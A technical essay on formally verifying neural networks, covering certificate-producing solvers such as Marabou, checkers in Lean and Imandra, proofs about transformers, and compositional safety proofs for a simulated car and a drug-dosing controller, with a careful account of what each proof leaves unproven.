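The small network from the robustness examples computes score = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 1.7. At the input (−1, 0) the score is −1.7, so the network picks the second class. Proving that it still picks that class when each coordinate changes by at most 1.2 means showing that the score stays negative for x₁ between −2.2 and 0.2 and x₂ between −1.2 and 1.2.

Both ReLU inputs, z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂, range from −3.4 to 1.4, so both ReLUs are undecided. Interval propagation gives an upper bound of 1.1 on the score, and the affine method gives 0.4. Neither is negative. Splitting on the signs of z₁ and z₂ works:

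```text
z₁ ≤ 0:                 h₁ = 0,  h₂ ≤ 1.4            score ≤ 1.4 − 1.7  =  −0.3
z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0:      h₂ = 0,  h₁ ≤ 1.4            score ≤ 1.4 − 1.7  =  −0.3
z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0:      h₁ + h₂ = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁      score ≤ 0.4 − 1.7  =  −1.3
```

The first case needs no second split, so three cases are enough. With n undecided ReLUs, there can be as many as 2ⁿ cases. Linear programming solves each case efficiently, because fixing the sign of every ReLU leaves only linear equations and inequalities. But a network with 300 undecided ReLUs, which is small by current standards, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ sign patterns, too many to check one by one. Practical verifiers therefore compute bounds first, to decide as many ReLUs as they can, and split only on the rest.

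Cleverer splitting probably cannot remove the problem altogether. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which Brau and colleagues give as the reason why most current research looks for incomplete methods. A short construction shows where the hardness comes from. Take a logical formula such as "(p or not q or r) and (…) and …", and ask whether some choice of true and false makes it true. This is the satisfiability problem, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves it quickly in every case. Now build a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable and add up these terms:

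```text
for each variable p:                    ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1)
for each clause, e.g. p or not q or r:  ReLU(1 − p − (1 − q) − r)
```

The first kind of term is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and positive in between. When the variables are all 0 or 1, the second kind is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. No term is ever negative, so the network outputs zero exactly when every variable is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. So even for networks with only one hidden layer, a verifier that could quickly decide whether the output is always positive could also solve the satisfiability problem quickly.

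One bad input proves that a property fails, and anyone can check that input by running the network. Evidence that a property holds has to rule out a violation on every input, and most complexity theorists doubt that a short proof always exists.

### The Farkas lemma

Complete verifiers are large programs, and most of them calculate in floating point. Proving one correct would be a huge job, and the proof would need repair after every new optimisation. The alternative is to let the solver search by any method, but require it to output a certificate that a small program can check.

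For linear inequalities, a nineteenth-century idea supplies the certificate. Suppose a solver reports that no numbers x and y satisfy all three of these conditions:

```text
x ≥ 1          rewritten:    −x      ≤  −1
y ≥ 0          rewritten:        −y  ≤   0
x + y ≤ 0                     x + y  ≤   0
                             ----------------
sum:                              0  ≤  −1
```

Adding the three rewritten inequalities cancels x and y and leaves 0 ≤ −1, which is false. The certificate is the list of multipliers (1, 1, 1). In general each inequality may need a different multiplier, and the multipliers must not be negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, writes the general statement for a system Av ≤ b:

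```text
Av ≤ b has no solution    exactly when    some list y has

y ≥ 0,   yᵀA = 0   and   yᵀb < 0
```

This is the Farkas lemma. A checker tests the three conditions on the right in exact fractions, so it doesn't matter how the solver found y. The certificate can also be short, because Gokavarapu shows that a system with d variables needs at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers.

The Lean tactic `linarith`, which finished the proof about the small network's score, works in this way:

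```lean
example (x y : ℝ) (h₁ : 1 ≤ x) (h₂ : 0 ≤ y) (h₃ : x + y ≤ 0) : False := by
  linarith
```

An untrusted algorithm searches for the multipliers, and the tactic uses them to build a proof term, which the kernel checks.

The same method closes the third case of the split. A counterexample there would need 2x₁ ≥ 1.7, but the box requires x₁ ≤ 0.2. Adding the first inequality to twice the second gives 1.7 ≤ 0.4, which is false.

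### Marabou's proof trees

Marabou, a complete verifier for networks with ReLUs and similar piecewise linear functions, can record its search as a tree. Each branching point splits the problem into cases, and each leaf holds the multipliers that refute one case. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a checker for these trees and proved it sound in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Imandra is not dependently typed, but they expect the work could in principle be repeated in Lean or Rocq.

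Marabou stores a question as a set of equations plus a lower and an upper bound for every variable. For a ReLU with input z and output h, it adds a variable a with the equation h − z − a = 0 and the bound a ≥ 0. Splitting the ReLU into its two cases then changes only bounds. The inactive case adds z ≤ 0 and h ≤ 0, and the active case adds z ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0, which forces h = z.

A leaf contains one multiplier w for each equation. The checker multiplies and adds the equations, which gives a new equation whose right-hand side is still zero. It then replaces every variable on the left by whichever of its bounds makes the term largest. If the total is negative even so, the left side can never equal zero and the case is impossible. In the example with x and y, call the sum s:

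```text
equation:      x + y − s = 0        1 ≤ x ≤ 5,   0 ≤ y ≤ 5,   −5 ≤ s ≤ 0
multiply by −1:   −x − y + s = 0
largest possible left side:   −1 − 0 + 0  =  −1  <  0
```

With this form, a wrong multiplier cannot make a checker that uses exact arithmetic accept a case that has a solution, because any multiple of a true equation is true. If Marabou's rounding makes a multiplier wrong, the total may not be negative, in which case the checker rejects the proof.

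In outline, the checker is a short recursive program:

```text
check(leaf w, bounds)  =  w refutes the equations within these bounds

check(split on ReLU i with subtrees left and right, bounds)  =
        i is a ReLU of this network
    and check(left,   bounds with zᵢ ≤ 0 and hᵢ ≤ 0)
    and check(right,  bounds with zᵢ ≥ 0 and aᵢ ≤ 0)
```

Marabou can also split a single variable's range at a number k, which the checker handles the same way. The soundness theorem states that if `check` returns true, no assignment satisfies the equations, the bounds and the ReLU constraints together. The proof is by induction on the tree. At a leaf, the Farkas argument applies. At a split, any solution has zᵢ ≤ 0 or zᵢ ≥ 0, so it satisfies the bounds of one of the two subtrees, but by the induction hypothesis neither subtree has a solution. The checker must test that i is a ReLU of the network, because otherwise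 a faulty proof could "split" three unrelated variables and lose solutions that fit neither side.

This proof uses only the easy half of the Farkas lemma: a certificate implies that there is no solution. The other half, that a certificate exists whenever there is no solution, is why a solver can always find one. If that half were false, the checker might have no certificate to accept, but it would still never accept a false claim.

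### What the verified checker costs

Desmartin and colleagues compared their checker with the unverified C++ checker that comes with Marabou. They took proofs from two sets of questions, one about a network that predicts collisions between two vehicles and the other about a network that steers a robot. They used only the proofs smaller than 5 megabytes, and both checkers accepted all of them.

| | Vehicle collisions | Robot navigation |
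|---|---|---|
| ReLUs in the network | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou's solving time, average | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Unverified C++ checker, average | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Verified Imandra checker, average | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

The verified checker takes four to five times as long as Marabou takes to find the proof and check it in C++. It is about 900 times slower than the C++ checker alone on one set and about 8,000 times slower on the other. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowdown to exact arithmetic and simple lists, which are convenient for proofs but slow when most of the entries are zero. Better data structures could probably remove much of the slowdown.

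The theorem also does not cover the tighter bounds that Marabou normally derives from the ReLUs as it runs, and larger networks need these bounds. For instance, if Marabou finds that z is at most 0, then h = ReLU(z) must be 0, even if the old upper bound on h was 7. The equation h − z − a = 0 is not enough to justify this step, because it allows a positive h when a is large enough. Desmartin and colleagues switched these steps off for their experiments. They have programmed the corresponding rules in Imandra but have not proved them sound. Their theorem also starts from the equations, so a user still has to trust the program that turned the network and the property into equations.

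### Making the proofs smaller

Marabou saves a proof for every tighter bound it derives, in case a later step depends on it, and these proofs can fill the computer's memory. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that removes the unnecessary ones. It starts from a refuted leaf, follows the dependencies backwards and discards every derived bound it doesn't reach.

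It can then discard some bounds that the leaf does use. Suppose the total at a leaf is −2 and includes a variable with coefficient 1, whose upper bound the solver had lowered from 1 to 0. Restoring the original bound raises the total to −1, which is still negative, so the derived bound and its proof can be discarded.

Over six sets of benchmarks, their best method made the proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but finding the proofs took up to 20% longer. On networks for drone collision avoidance, with 300 ReLUs each, the average proof shrank from about 302,000 lists of multipliers to about 53,000. The larger gain was in memory. With 16 gigabytes, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 questions. With only the dependency analysis added, it never ran out and proved 107 properties instead of 82, although it hit the five-hour time limit on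 29 questions.

The largest network in these experiments classifies MNIST digits and has 1,750 ReLUs in seven layers of 250. Isac and colleagues included every competition benchmark that the proof-producing version of Marabou could reasonably handle, so the experiments give a fair idea of the network sizes it can verify. Even after minimisation, the C++ checker needed an average of 365 seconds for each proof about this network. If the Imandra checker were still 900 times slower, it would need almost four days per proof, and it would first need soundness proofs for the missing rules.

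A different way to save work is to verify a smaller network in place of the original. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose a proof in two parts:

```text
1.  the smaller network has the property
2.  if the smaller network has the property, so does the original
```

One way to shrink the network is to remove hidden units and replace their contribution to the next layer with a range. Suppose two units always output between 0.8 and 1.2, and a unit in the next layer multiplies them by 2 and −1. Their joint contribution lies between 2 · 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.4 and 2 · 1.2 − 0.8 = 1.6. The smaller network drops both units and adds an unknown number from [0.4, 1.6] to the next unit's bias. Its output is a range that contains the original output, so if every value in the range satisfies the property, the original network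 does too.

Marabou can already produce the first part of the proof, and the new work concerns the second. If the ranges are too wide, the method puts some units back and tries again. Elboher and colleagues describe this as work in progress and leave implementation and measurement for later, so how much it saves is not yet known.

### Checking an external solver in Lean

TorchLean divides the labour in the same way, with affine bounds as the certificate. An external solver may choose the slope α for every undecided ReLU and supply bounds for every node, and a Lean program recomputes each node from the ones before it. On the 30 questions about MNIST networks, George and colleagues obtained these results:

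| Bounds computed by | Method | Settled, of 30 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | intervals | 0 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | affine | 6 | 22.60 s |
| Lean | affine, with imported slopes | 6 | 14.21 s |
| External solver, CPU | affine, with optimised slopes | 13 | 8.39 s |
| External solver, GPU | affine, with optimised slopes | 13 | 7.67 s |

Importing good slopes made the Lean program faster but did not settle any more questions. George and colleagues think that further progress needs better bounds inside the network, or splitting. The 13 answers in the last two rows come from the external solver, and they count as checked only if the Lean program successfully replays the corresponding bounds. The certificate format allows splits, with one set of bounds per case, but checking time then grows with the number of cases. Work to reimplement the solver's full search in Lean is still under way.

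The six questions settled in Lean are also weaker than six Lean theorems. The program calculates with Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, which the kernel cannot reason about, so the run ends with a program printing "safe", and no proof term for that network reaches the kernel. Someone who relies on the answer has to trust

- Lean's compiler and the processor,
- that rounding never moved a bound to the wrong side of zero, and
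- the Python script that converts the network and the property into Lean's input format.

George and colleagues could remove the assumption about rounding, because they have defined interval arithmetic on their bit-level model of float32, rounding every lower end down and every upper end up, and proved the individual operations sound. But the arithmetic is slow. The controller step searches for inputs on which the controller violates a stability condition. With only ten candidates and a network 100 units wide, it took about 1,212 seconds in this arithmetic and 0.015 seconds in Python. The Python version found nine violations and the Lean version seven.

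Searching for violations gains less than any other step from slow, exactly specified arithmetic, because anyone can confirm a violation afterwards by evaluating the network at the point the search found. This timing is therefore a reason to leave the search to Python, but it is weak evidence of how long it takes to check a proof.

### What solvers manage without proofs

Solvers that produce no certificates can verify much larger networks. They compete every year in VNN-COMP, where each problem consists of a network in the ONNX format and a file specifying the property. The solver α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised affine bounds with splitting, won every year from 2021 to 2025. Solvers must supply the violating input when they report a violation, but they don't have to supply a proof when they report that none exists.

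Since 2022 the benchmarks have included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights and biases, about ten thousand times as many as the drone networks have. But the number of weights is a poor measure of difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 questions allow a change in a single pixel, while others allow changes in all 150,528 input numbers. When very little of the input can change, nearly every ReLU's input keeps its sign, so the solver has few cases to split. A network of a few hundred ReLUs can be harder to verify if the question covers a large part of its input space, as the questions about the drone networks do.

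### A billion parameters, if the training cooperates

The Lipschitz check doesn't require splitting, but on large networks the product of the layers' operator norms is usually too large to be useful. Most networks built for the check have had at most 32 million parameters.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trains image classifiers with one to two billion parameters. Their weight matrices are orthogonal, which means that they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Each matrix therefore has a norm of exactly 1, and the product of the norms is also 1, however many matrices there are. An ordinary training step would not keep the matrices orthogonal, so *LipNeXt* updates each one by multiplying it by another orthogonal matrix.

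Image networks usually also contain convolutions, which combine each pixel with its neighbours. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapping around at the edges, preserves all distances only if all it does is shift the image and possibly flip its sign, so they replace convolutions with shifts. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the share of images both certified and correctly classified rose by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at a radius of 1, and it was still rising with model size.

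The radius is small for such images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every number in a 224-by-224 colour image by 0.0026, which is less than one step of an 8-bit image, moves the image by a distance of 1. The matrices are also only approximately orthogonal, because the program cuts off an infinite series at each step and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data. A machine-checked certificate would have to bound this error and also the rounding error in the network, as Murray did for much smaller networks.

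These models are as large as some language models, but they contain no attention layers, which the Lipschitz check cannot handle. The method therefore does not carry over to language models.

### Proofs about transformers

Transformers, the networks behind language models, have a finite number of possible inputs of any given length, so in principle one can prove things about them by trying every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) starts from this method and studies very small transformers trained to output the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy.

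A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the model works. Suppose its attention mechanism gives most of the weight to the largest number and the rest of the model copies that number to the output. We can then calculate how much more weight the model gives the larger number in each pair, and combine the worst cases into a lower bound on the accuracy. There are only 64² = 4,096 pairs. But the worst cases for different pairs may never occur together in one input, so the bound comes out lower than the true accuracy, much as interval bounds are loose when they ignore the connection between two units.

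Gross and colleagues tried 102 such proof strategies on 151 models. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, and proofs based on a more faithful account of the model's mechanism gave tighter ones. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that followed no pattern they could describe. A proof has to use a worst-case bound for this part at each step, and the resulting errors accumulate. This is discouraging for larger models, where the patterns are harder to find and trying every input is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of a thousand tokens.

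Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, works with real language models: GPT-2 small, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. A transformer is a stack of blocks, and BlockCert writes each block out in a simple explicit format, with a certificate of how closely this copy matches the original. In Lean, Andric proved how the errors of the individual blocks add up:

```text
Suppose that, for every input, copy i differs from block i by at most εᵢ,
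and that block i and its copy both have Lipschitz constant Lᵢ. Then

‖copy of model(x) − model(x)‖   ≤   sum over i of   εᵢ · Lᵢ₊₁ · Lᵢ₊₂ · … · L_last
```

An error in one block passes through all the later ones, and each can multiply its size by at most that block's Lipschitz constant. The theorem holds for any stack of functions, but its conditions are hard to meet for an actual model.

The εᵢ must hold for every input, but Andric measured them on only a few prompts. The TinyLlama measurements used four short prompts totaling 90 tokens and a second set of ten totaling 251. A block counts as certified if at least 94% of the tokens are within a small tolerance and the model's loss passes a similar test. Andric is open about this limit and calls the certificates "replayable, hash-tied empirical summaries". The copies use the original weights unchanged, so the errors come only from numerical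 differences between two programs doing the same calculation. A close match therefore doesn't show that anyone has simplified or understood the block.

The Lipschitz constants are a bigger problem. For the five TinyLlama blocks that Andric lists, the estimates range from about 160,000 to 600,000, and part of each estimate holds only within a limited region. If all 21 of TinyLlama's blocks after the first had the smallest of these constants, the first block's error of 0.002 would contribute about 4 × 10¹⁰⁶ to the bound. The largest difference Andric observed anywhere in the model was 2.13.

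BlockCert combines a proved theorem with measurements on a few hundred tokens, but together these give no useful bound on how TinyLlama or Llama behaves on other text.

Some theorems apply even to the largest language models because they hold for all weights. The backpropagation theorem covers a graph of any size, and so would a proof that a causal mask hides later tokens. Such a proof is no harder for a model with a trillion parameters than for a small one. But it also applies to a model with random weights, so it cannot establish any behavior learned in training, such as refusing a dangerous request.

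## Can a proof cover the system that a network controls?

A car can leave the road because its steering network gave a bad command, but also because the wind was too strong or a sensor was wrong. Neural solvers such as Marabou prove inequalities between a network's inputs and outputs, and their input languages cannot describe wind or roads. Proof assistants can describe both, but they become very slow when working with a trained network's weights.

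*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of tool in one proof. It connects them with Vehicle, a language in which the user states once what the network has to do. Vehicle's compiler turns this statement into queries for Marabou and a file for Rocq, Agda, Isabelle/HOL or Imandra. It can also produce a loss function for training the network towards the required behaviour.

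Call the network N, the ordinary software around it S, and the model of the physical world W. The goal is a safety property Φ of the whole system W(S(N)). Daggitt and colleagues look for a property ψ of the network alone and prove two statements:

```text
1.   ψ(N)                                            with a neural solver
2.   for every function f:   ψ(f)  ⇒  Φ(W(S(f)))     in a proof assistant
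```

Substituting N for f gives Φ(W(S(N))). The second statement covers every function with the property ψ, so the proof assistant never needs the weights, and a retrained network requires only a new run of the solver. Choosing ψ takes the most thought. It must be strong enough for the second proof, but a real network must satisfy it and the solver must be able to express it.

### The car in a crosswind

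The simulated car on a straight, windy road shows how one finds such a property. Boyer, Green and Moore published the original version in 1990, with a hand-written controller instead of a network. The road is 6 units wide. Let p be the car's sideways distance from the centre, v its sideways velocity, w the wind speed and s the latest sensor reading. In each time step these change as follows, where a prime marks the new value:

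```text
w′  =  w + d             |d| ≤ 1          the wind shifts
p′  =  p + v + w′                         the car moves
s′  =  p′ + e′           |e′| ≤ 0.25      the sensor measures the new position
v′  =  v + c(s′, s)                       the controller changes the velocity
```

The controller c receives only the new and the previous sensor reading. If the wind then stayed the same, the car's next position would be p′ + v′ + w′. Since v + w′ is the distance the car has just moved, p′ − p, this equals 2p′ − p + c. A controller with perfect sensors could bring the car back to the centre by choosing c = p − 2p′. With real sensors, the best it can do is c = s − 2s′, and ψ limits how far the network may stray from that:

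```text
if |s′| ≤ 3.25 and |s| ≤ 3.25, then   |c(s′, s) + 2s′ − s|  <  1.25
```

Suppose the car starts at rest in the centre and the wind rises from 0 to 1. The car drifts to p = 1, and the sensor reads 1.25. The ideal command is 0 − 2 · 1.25 = −2.5. If the wind stays at 1, the next position is 1 − 2.5 + 1 = −0.5, which differs from zero only because of the sensor error.

Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda, by induction over the steps, that every controller with this property keeps the car on the road. The 2026 paper repeats the proof in the other three systems. For the induction one needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and survives every step. This one works:

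```text
|p + v + w| < 2          |s − p| ≤ 0.25          |s| ≤ 3.25
```

It holds at the start if all the values are zero. Suppose it holds before some step. The new position is p + v + w + d, and the wind shift d is at most 1 in size, so |p′| < 3 and the car is still on the road. The new reading is then within 3.25 of zero, so the property of the controller applies. It remains to show that the sum is still below 2:

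```text
p′ + v′ + w′   =   2p′ − p + c   =   (c + 2s′ − s)  −  2e′  +  e

|p′ + v′ + w′|   <   1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25   =   2
```

Here e is the previous sensor error, s − p. In Lean, this last step takes a few lines:

```lean
theorem step (p v w s d e c : ℝ)
    (hs : |s - p| ≤ 1/4) (he : |e| ≤ 1/4)
    (hc : |c + 2 * (p + v + w + d + e) - s| < 5/4) :
    |(p + v + w + d) + (v + c) + (w + d)| < 2 := by
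  rw [abs_lt] at hc ⊢
  rw [abs_le] at hs he
  constructor <;> linarith [hs.1, hs.2, he.1, he.2, hc.1, hc.2]
```

In the Lean version, `e` is the new sensor error. The calculation also shows where the number 1.25 comes from. The car may drift up to 3 units from the centre. A wind shift can account for 1 unit and sensor errors for 0.75, which leaves 1.25 for the network's deviation from the ideal command.

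Marabou then has to show that the trained network has the property. The network takes rescaled readings x = (s + 4)/8, so Vehicle rewrites the inequality in terms of x₀, x₁ and the output y:

```text
0.09375 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.90625        0.09375 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.90625

question 1:   can   16x₀ − 8x₁ + y  ≤  2.75 ?
question 2:   can   16x₀ − 8x₁ + y  ≥  5.25 ?
```

The network has the property if the answer to both questions is no. The user never has to read the questions, because the Vehicle file gives the property in metres. An engineer who knows cars but not neural networks can check the property there.

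The formula s − 2s′ would steer this car better than a network trained to approximate it, and Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy. A network might be useful if the car also had to save fuel or avoid obstacles. The proof would still apply, provided the network's output stayed within 1.25 of the formula's.

### Proofs for a limited time

Most automatic tools for such systems, for example CORA and JuliaReach, use reachability analysis. They start from a set of possible states, compute a set that contains every state the system can be in one step later, and repeat this for each later step. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the system is safe for the number of steps computed. According to Daggitt and colleagues, this number rarely exceeds a few hundred.

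The sets have to be somewhat too large, because their exact shapes soon become too complicated to store, and the excess grows with each step. The simplest version, which uses a separate interval for each variable, fails on the crosswind car at the second step. After the first step, the position and the wind are both between −1 and 1. The sensor reads between −1.25 and 1.25, so the velocity is between −3.75 and 3.75. After the second step, the wind is between −2 and 2, and the interval for the position reaches 1 + 3.75 + 2 = 6.75, more than twice the distance to the edge of the road. Real tools delay the problem by using shapes that preserve some of the relations between variables.

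A reachability tool can sometimes prove safety for all time, if a later set lies inside an earlier one. This cannot happen here, even with exact sets, because the wind can shift by 1 in the same direction at every step, so after n steps its speed can be anything up to n. The induction still works because it bounds the sum p + v + w and needs no limit on the wind itself.

### Earlier proofs in KeYmaera X

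Physical systems change continuously, and KeYmaera X, a theorem prover without dependent types, specialises in systems that combine differential equations with discrete decisions. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) gives the simple example of a car following another that drives at constant speed. If the rear car is faster by v and can brake at rate B, it needs a gap of more than v²/(2B) to avoid a collision. A safe controller has to keep the gap above this amount or brake.

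Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turn proofs of this kind into proofs about networks. They start with a KeYmaera X proof that the system stays safe indefinitely as long as the controller chooses from a set of permitted actions. They then derive a formula that specifies the permitted actions in each state, and a solver has to prove that the network always picks one of them. These formulas usually contain squares, like the v² above, but ordinary neural network solvers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore enclose the curved boundaries between straight lines, run an ordinary solver, and test each violation it reports against the original formula.

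They applied this to eight networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each has 270 ReLUs and is used after a different previous instruction. When the other aircraft is in level flight, two of the networks are safe and six are not. After an instruction to climb, one of the six can advise the pilot to descend instead, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. A partial search found that the two safe networks can also fail when the other aircraft is climbing or descending.

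These proofs cover unlimited time and more complicated physics than the crosswind car's, but Daggitt and colleagues point out that Teuber and colleagues connected the solver's proof to the KeYmaera X proof by hand. Teuber's group proved on paper that the method is valid, but no program checks that the property the solver proved is the one the KeYmaera X proof requires. In Vehicle, both properties come from the same file.

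### A dosing device in Rocq

The largest example in the 2026 paper is a device that gives a patient the antibiotic vancomycin. A network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units sets each dose based on the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The safety property is that the concentration never exceeds a limit, 30 in the example.

Daggitt and colleagues use a one-compartment model, which treats the body as a single container of blood. The drug enters the blood at a rate set by a constant kₐ and leaves it at a rate set by kₑ. If V is the volume of blood, a dose D raises the concentration after time t by

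```text
C(D, t)  =  D · kₐ / (V · (kₐ − kₑ))  ·  ( exp(−kₑ·t) − exp(−kₐ·t) )
```

The concentration rises, peaks at time t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ), and falls from then on. With the values in the example (kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10), the peak comes after about 0.25 units of time, and each unit of drug adds about 0.0415 to the peak concentration.

The device gives doses at regular intervals, and the total concentration is the sum of the curves for all doses so far. For a dose the device has not given yet, t and the formula's value are both negative, so the Rocq definition replaces negative values with zero.

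A sum of many such curves can have a complicated shape. Daggitt and colleagues avoid analysing it by requiring that the interval between doses be at least t*. When the device gives a new dose, every earlier one has then already peaked. From that moment the old doses together never contribute more than they do now, and the new dose never contributes more than its peak. It is therefore enough if the network satisfies

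```text
current concentration  +  C(new dose, t*)   ≤   30
```

for every current concentration between 0 and 30. This is the property for Marabou. The drug's curve is not linear, but its height at the fixed time t* is proportional to the dose, so the condition is linear in the network's output. At a current concentration of 10, for example, a dose of 400 passes because 10 + 16.6 is below 30, and a dose of 500 fails.

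The exact factor involves exponentials of an irrational number, which Marabou cannot handle. Vehicle uses decimal bounds instead. It gives Marabou 0.415 as an upper bound for exp(−kₑ·t*) and 0.3227 as a lower bound for exp(−kₐ·t*), and CoqInterval's tactic proves in Rocq that these are correct. The theorem, slightly simplified, is:

```text
Suppose that doses are at least t* apart and that, for every C from 0 to 30,
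    C + C(network(C), t*)  ≤  30.
Then for every starting concentration from 0 to 30, every number of doses
and every time t,
    0  ≤  total concentration at time t  ≤  30.
```

The proof is by induction on the number of doses. Before the latest dose, the bound holds by the induction hypothesis. Afterwards, the old doses contribute at most what they did when the device gave the new one, the new dose contributes at most its peak, and the network's property bounds their sum. The Rocq proof of this short argument has about 1,200 lines and uses about 200 definitions and lemmas from Rocq's libraries, many of them about derivatives, limits and logarithms. Daggitt and colleagues also had to prove a missing lemma about the derivative of the larger of two functions, which is now in the MathComp Analysis library. They believe this is the first proof in a general-purpose proof assistant that a continuous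 system with a network controller is safe for unlimited time.

The difficult part of the argument hardly matters with the example's numbers, because the doses are 2 units of time apart and even the largest dose the property allows, about 722, leaves a concentration of only about 0.26 when the next one is due. The Rocq proof doesn't depend on these numbers, so it also covers drugs that build up from dose to dose. However, each new set of values requires a new run of Marabou.

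### What the combined proof takes on trust

Marabou's answer enters Rocq as an assumption. For the car, the file that Vehicle generates includes these two declarations:

```text
Parameter controller : InputVector -> OutputVector.
Axiom safe : forall x, safeInput x -> safeOutput x.
```

The first introduces a function without defining it, and the second assumes that it has the required property. Rocq has no access to the weights, so it would accept the same file for a network that steers off the road. In Agda, Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network file together with Marabou's answer, and the proof stops working if someone retrains the network without running Marabou again. Anyone who relies on the final theorem has to trust

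- Marabou's answer, for which Rocq checks no certificate, although a checker like the one in Imandra could in principle supply one,
- both of Vehicle's translations, into Marabou's questions and into the proof assistant's language, and
- that the network on the device computes what Marabou assumed, including any effects of rounding.

Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the translation into Marabou queries is sound. Their argument for the translation into proof assistants is only on paper, and it assumes that Vehicle's type checker and several other parts are correct. They consider a mismatch unlikely because the language is so small.

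The files printed in the 2026 paper show that this is a real risk. The Agda version of the car example correctly rescales a reading s to (s + 4)/8. The Rocq version omits the brackets, and by Rocq's usual rules s + 4/8 means s + 0.5. A reading of 2 metres therefore becomes 0.75 in Agda and 2.5 in Rocq, so the Rocq axiom is about inputs that Marabou never examined. Rocq cannot detect the error, and the induction does not depend on the rescaling because it uses only the inequality between the readings and the command.

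The dosing example has a smaller mismatch. Marabou has trouble with strict inequalities, so Daggitt and colleagues adapted the property before running it. In the exported file, the network always gives a dose greater than zero, and that dose is less than 0.001 when the concentration is between 29.7 and 30. The theorem requires a dose of zero at exactly 30, so the file's assumptions, as printed, contradict the theorem's condition at that point. A dose of 0.001 could hardly harm anyone, since it raises the concentration by only about 0.00004.

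Part of the difficulty is that the languages connecting these tools have had no exact definition. Most solvers read the property from a file in a format called VNN-LIB and the network from an ONNX file. The first version of VNN-LIB had no formal grammar or semantics, and solvers implemented incompatible variants. ONNX has no formal semantics either. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) quotes its documentation for convolution, which amounts to one sentence saying that the operator takes an input and a filter and computes the output.

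*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the grammar, types and meaning of a new version of the VNN-LIB format and formalises all three in Agda. A question in the new format is true if some input satisfies all its conditions. The formalisation makes it possible to prove that a tool like Vehicle generates the right question, or that a checker accepts only correct answers. The definition leaves what an ONNX file computes as a parameter, so a new release of ONNX does not require a new version of VNN-LIB. A working group has been writing a formal definition of part of ONNX since 2024 and has not announced a release date.

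The new version also makes the choice of arithmetic explicit. A user can declare a network's inputs and outputs as 32-bit floating-point numbers, so that the solver must answer for the rounded computation. If the user declares them as real numbers instead, the solver is allowed to ignore rounding, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that its answer may then be wrong for the network as it runs.

### The model and the patient

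Even if every tool in the chain is correct, the dosing theorem covers only the formula C(D, t) and the numbers in it. Daggitt and colleagues call the one-compartment model simplistic and mention that more detailed ones exist. The model's absorption term suits a drug that enters the blood gradually, such as one taken by mouth. For serious infections, hospitals normally give vancomycin as a slow infusion into a vein, which requires a different formula.

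The constants can also change. Vancomycin can damage the kidneys, which remove most of it from the blood. Suppose kₑ falls from 3.5 to 0.35 during treatment. The device still uses the old value, so at a concentration near zero it may give the full 722 units. In a patient with the new value, this dose raises the concentration to a peak of about 58, almost twice the limit. The Rocq theorem remains true, because it applies only to a patient with the old value of kₑ.

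Some of the gaps are easier to overlook because they are in the definitions. The theorem's total concentration includes only doses from the device, so it leaves out any drug already in the blood at the start, even though that drug affects the choice of the first dose. Marabou's result covers patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms. The theorem sets only an upper limit on the concentration, so a device that gave almost no drug would satisfy it while leaving the infection untreated.

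Brian Cantwell Smith described the general problem in his 1985 essay *The Limits of Correctness*. He began with an incident in 1960, when the American early-warning radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon and reported a large missile attack. The designers' model of what could appear over the horizon did not include the moon. Smith argued that every program works with such a model, which leaves out most of the world. A correctness proof compares the program with a specification written in terms of the same model. The proof can show that these two descriptions agree, which Smith thought would be better called relative consistency. It does not show whether the model fits the world, and there is no comparable theory for that question.

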